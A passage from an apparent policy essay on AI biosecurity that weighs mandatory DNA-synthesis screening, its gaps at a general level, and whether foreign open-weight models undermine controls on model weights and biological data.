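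In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government promised to enforce the funding requirement instead of relying on companies' own assurances, but a laboratory without federal funding could still use a seller that doesn't screen. In March 2026, Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield were still discussing the case for mandatory screening in *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*.

Congress could require all DNA sellers to check their buyers without settling any of the legal questions about models. DNA sold to a laboratory is a physical product, like a chemical or a drug. Unlike a law against publishing a sequence, checking the buyer does not stop anyone from publishing or reading it.

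Screening has technical gaps. A customer can split a dangerous sequence into fragments, order them from different companies and join them later, so no seller sees the whole order. Hopkins suggests that a third party collect reports of suspicious fragments, so that sellers can be warned without seeing each other's customer records, though Congress would probably have to pay for it. A newly designed sequence may also resemble nothing on the list of known dangers. An attacker may not need a seller if he takes a pathogen from a sick animal or makes DNA on a machine in his own laboratory.

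### Models from other countries

All these national controls face the objection that an attacker can use a foreign model. The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese developers, and an order to an American company cannot recall a file that people in dozens of countries already have. The Stimson Center article cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that open models trail the best closed ones by only six to nine months. The article concludes that restricting access works only in the short term, gives too much power to a few companies and agencies, and diverts money from better defences.

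The objection is strong against long-term limits on weights and hosted access. A company that had to withhold a useful model for years would lose customers to foreign rivals, and attackers would lose little. The government could try to keep foreign weights out of the United States, but Americans have a First Amendment right to receive information from abroad, and the Berman Amendment would limit the use of sanctions. Even a successful import ban would not affect an attacker in another country.

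Supporters of controls can reply that a delay of six to nine months is useful if the government uses it to prepare. A safeguard on the newest American model could give officials time to test what the model can do and warn DNA sellers about new methods. The estimate describes models in general. An open model might trail by much more or less in virology, depending on what its developers trained it on, so the government would have to test it to find out.

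Building stronger defences, the article's alternative, suits computer security better than biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, but a new vaccine takes months to test and manufacture, and people still have to take it. Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield discuss this imbalance between attack and defence as part of the case for mandatory DNA screening. Delay is more valuable when defences take longer to build, although few biological defences can be ready in six months.

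Foreign models weaken controls on DNA much less than controls on weights, because a screening company checks the order whatever model the customer used. They also weaken data controls less. Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield note that laboratories in the United States generate most of the data in the higher risk levels, so American rules could slow foreign biological models too. But a customer can order DNA from a country that does not require screening, and once a laboratory anywhere publishes a dataset, developers everywhere can train on it. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues accept that data controls will work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules.
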